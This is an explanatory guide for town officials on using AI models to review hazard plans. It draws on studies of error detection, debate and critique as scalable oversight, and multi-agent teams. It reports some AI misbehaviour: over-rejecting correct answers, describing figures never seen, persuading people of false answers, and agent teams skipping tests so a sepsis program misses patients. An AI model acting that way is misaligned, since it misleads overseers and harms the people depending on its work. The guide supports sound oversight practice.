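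The instructions given to an AI reviewer also affect how many errors it finds. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in research papers, such as a number in the abstract that contradicted the results. Two older open-weight models found 12.1% of them when asked for an ordinary review, and 22.2% when told to cross-check the numbers and figures. Current models would probably do better, but an employee who pastes in a plan and asks "Is this good?" is still asking for an ordinary review. About half of the reviews written without access to the figures described them anyway, so a clerk should make sure the AI reviewer has received every appendix.

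AI reviewers also raise false alarms. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model reviewing its own answers detected more errors than any other reviewer, but it rejected 35% of the correct answers. It made 6.6 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 2.3 for a reviewer from another model family. A clerk who has to investigate six or seven objections to find one real fault may stop reading them.

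A clerk can run one test without knowing the answer. The clerk asks a model, in separate chats, whether the pump station is above the flood level and whether it is below it. A model that says yes to both must be wrong about one. Gorbett and colleagues used such pairs to find errors that two models shared. After they corrected for the models' tendency to answer "yes," the pairs exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' text answers. The test can't expose a model that accepts the false statement and rejects the true one, because those two answers are consistent.

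### Critique and debate

Researchers who study *scalable oversight* look for ways in which people, or weaker models, can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. A clerk with an engineering appendix has a small version of this problem. In the simplest method, critique, one model gives an answer, a second explains whether it agrees, and a judge decides whether the answer is right. Debate adds a contest:

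1. Two models receive opposite answers to the same question.
2. Each writes an argument for its answer without seeing the other's.
3. They read each other's arguments and reply, usually for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The judge, who may know less than either model, chooses an answer.

Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate in 2018, hoping that refuting a lie would be easier than defending one. Results before 2025 were mixed. Debate helped when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but it did little when the judge could see everything. A town clerk is usually closer to the second situation, able to read the whole plan but without the training to assess it.

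The newest results with people as judges are more encouraging. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technical topics. About half began with a false belief. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the share of correct judgments from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, right or wrong, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance.

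That is a real improvement, but the question had only two possible answers, and people were still wrong 42% of the time after the debate. The most useful result for a council is that groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5% when people judged the debate separately and then voted. Discussing the debate after judging it added nothing. Council members might therefore do better to write down their votes on a technical question before discussing it.

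*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern from an earlier experiment, in which people judged claims about COVID-19 and could question the AI systems. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser left it at about 60%. The adviser did the most harm when it argued for a false answer to people who had started with the right one, about half of whom changed their minds. A lone chatbot that reviews a plan can likewise persuade a clerk who remembers the flood correctly that the memory is wrong.

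A busy office may want a model to judge the debate too. When Carro and colleagues tried this, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but that drop may have been due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) helps explain why results vary. In the study, weaker models judged stronger models' answers to coding and logic problems, with a critic that was free to agree or disagree. The critic helped in three of five pairings. In those three, it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarizing them. Later rounds of argument added no measurable benefit, so a single critique gave most of the improvement.

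If this carries over to people, a town can skip the debate and ask a second model for one critique. A current model will often know more about flood modeling than the clerk, which meets one of the two conditions. The other condition, that the clerk can check the objection, is harder to meet. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that when an AI was wrong about a factual claim, people who saw its verdict, evidence and reasoning did worse than people without help. A clerk should therefore ask the second model for passages to look up rather than a verdict on the plan.

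### Where an AI reviewer lacks the facts

AI review suits the parts of a plan that can be checked against documents the model has been given. The model can compare an ordinance with the zoning code, add up a budget, find contradictions between pages, or list standard hazards the plan omits. It may also notice when a conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence, as when a plan ranks flooding first but spends nearly all its money on wildfire.

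Other parts depend on facts that no model has, such as which culvert failed in the last storm. If two models debated that question, a judge could compare only the quality of their writing. Questions about what residents are willing to pay for or give up shouldn't go to an AI reviewer at all.

An engineering estimate lies between these cases. A model can check that a flood study used the right formula and the current rainfall tables, but it can't tell whether somebody measured the creek in the right place. A town should list field measurements like this separately and have a surveyor, or a resident who knows the creek, confirm them before anyone argues about the result.

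### When AI agents review each other

Some AI products divide a job among several *agents*, which are models that can carry out a series of steps and use software tools. One agent might write a plan's flood chapter, another might write its budget, and a third might review both. Adding agents can make the result worse, even though the arrangement resembles a well-staffed office.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, made up of a manager and eight programmers. One task was to build a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a cost limit that made this impossible, so the agents had to choose how to balance the two.

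With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, and there was little difference for the two least capable models. In another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A town therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how well its model performs alone.

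In the sepsis task, most of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it was missing patients, or try to fix it, and these three differences accounted for 84% of the gap. They explained less of the gap in the news task.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried having dedicated reviewers, fellow programmers or the manager approve each piece of work. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Naming one agent as safety lead, with the power to change anyone's work, helped on most models. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written statement of what the whole system had to achieve. The study used only Claude models, and most of the work was programming, so its figures don't apply to hazard plans.

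Tromsø's school report had much the same problem. A town that uses a team of agents should name one person who is responsible for the whole plan and can send any part of it back. Telling every agent or employee to review the others is not a substitute for this.

### Which passages reach a reviewer

A shared engineer with three hours to review a plan can't read all of it, so a town might have an AI model pick out the uncertain passages. The engineer then won't catch errors in the passages that the model doesn't flag.

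*Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026), a November study of AI assurance in public services, shows how much can depend on this step. Yorke had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into policy topics, using eight versions of the setup. The versions differed in choices a public body might reasonably make, such as whether to include examples in the prompt. Their accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%.

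Yorke then applied one hypothetical rule to all eight that would send an answer to a human reviewer if the model's confidence score was below 0.99. The share of answers it flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. In a plan with 200 claims, an engineer would receive about two claims under one setup and 82 under another.

Even in the version that flagged only 0.9% of answers, about 31% of the unflagged answers disagreed with the human coders' labels. That version had the model reason before answering, and the score may have come from a point before the final answer, so the figure partly reflects how Yorke extracted the score. But a town that buys such a tool probably won't know how the vendor calculates its scores.

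Sending only disagreements to a person has a similar weakness. On 191 questions, all eight versions agreed on a label that differed from the human coders' label. Some of the human labels may be wrong, but a rule that flags only disagreements among the versions would not have sent any of these questions to a person. Yorke didn't test how well people would have reviewed the flagged answers. Whatever the rule, the engineer should also receive a random sample of the unflagged claims.

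### Who controls the reviewer

If the employee who wrote the draft also chooses the AI reviewer and writes its instructions, that employee controls how thorough the review is. A vendor that sells both the drafting tool and the reviewer has a reason to keep objections rare. The council, or a member it names, should therefore choose the reviewer and approve its instructions before drafting begins. Towns that share an engineer should pay a fixed yearly fee, so that the engineer loses no income by rejecting a plan.

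The reviewer's report should go to the council as well as the clerk. A clerk who receives 12 objections on the day of the vote may pass on only the three that are easy to answer. A one-page list with the location of each problem, the reviewer's evidence and what the clerk did about it would make it harder to leave out the rest. Even then, a council that accepts every recommendation from the reviewer has only moved real authority from the drafter to the reviewer.

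Review is hardest when two AI systems disagree about something that nobody in town can judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to narrow such a dispute. Two models that had given different answers to an expert-level question looked for the *crux*, the premise or step on which they differed, and could change their answers. A weaker AI judge then chose correctly 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate. The method can fail when both models settle on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an "agreement trap." A council should ask for the crux but keep a record of the original disagreement, since a consensus would hide it.

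Suppose the drafting model estimates the flood level at the creek as 412 feet and the reviewing model estimates 415. The clerk asks each model what its figure depends on. If one used an old flood map, the clerk can settle the disagreement by finding out which map is in force. If both used the current map but differ on how much water a new subdivision will add, nobody at town hall can settle it, and asking three more chatbots would add little.

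The council can send that one question to the shared engineer, who should need far less time to answer it than to review the whole plan. If the engineer is busy until spring, the council can use the more cautious figure, 415 feet, until then.
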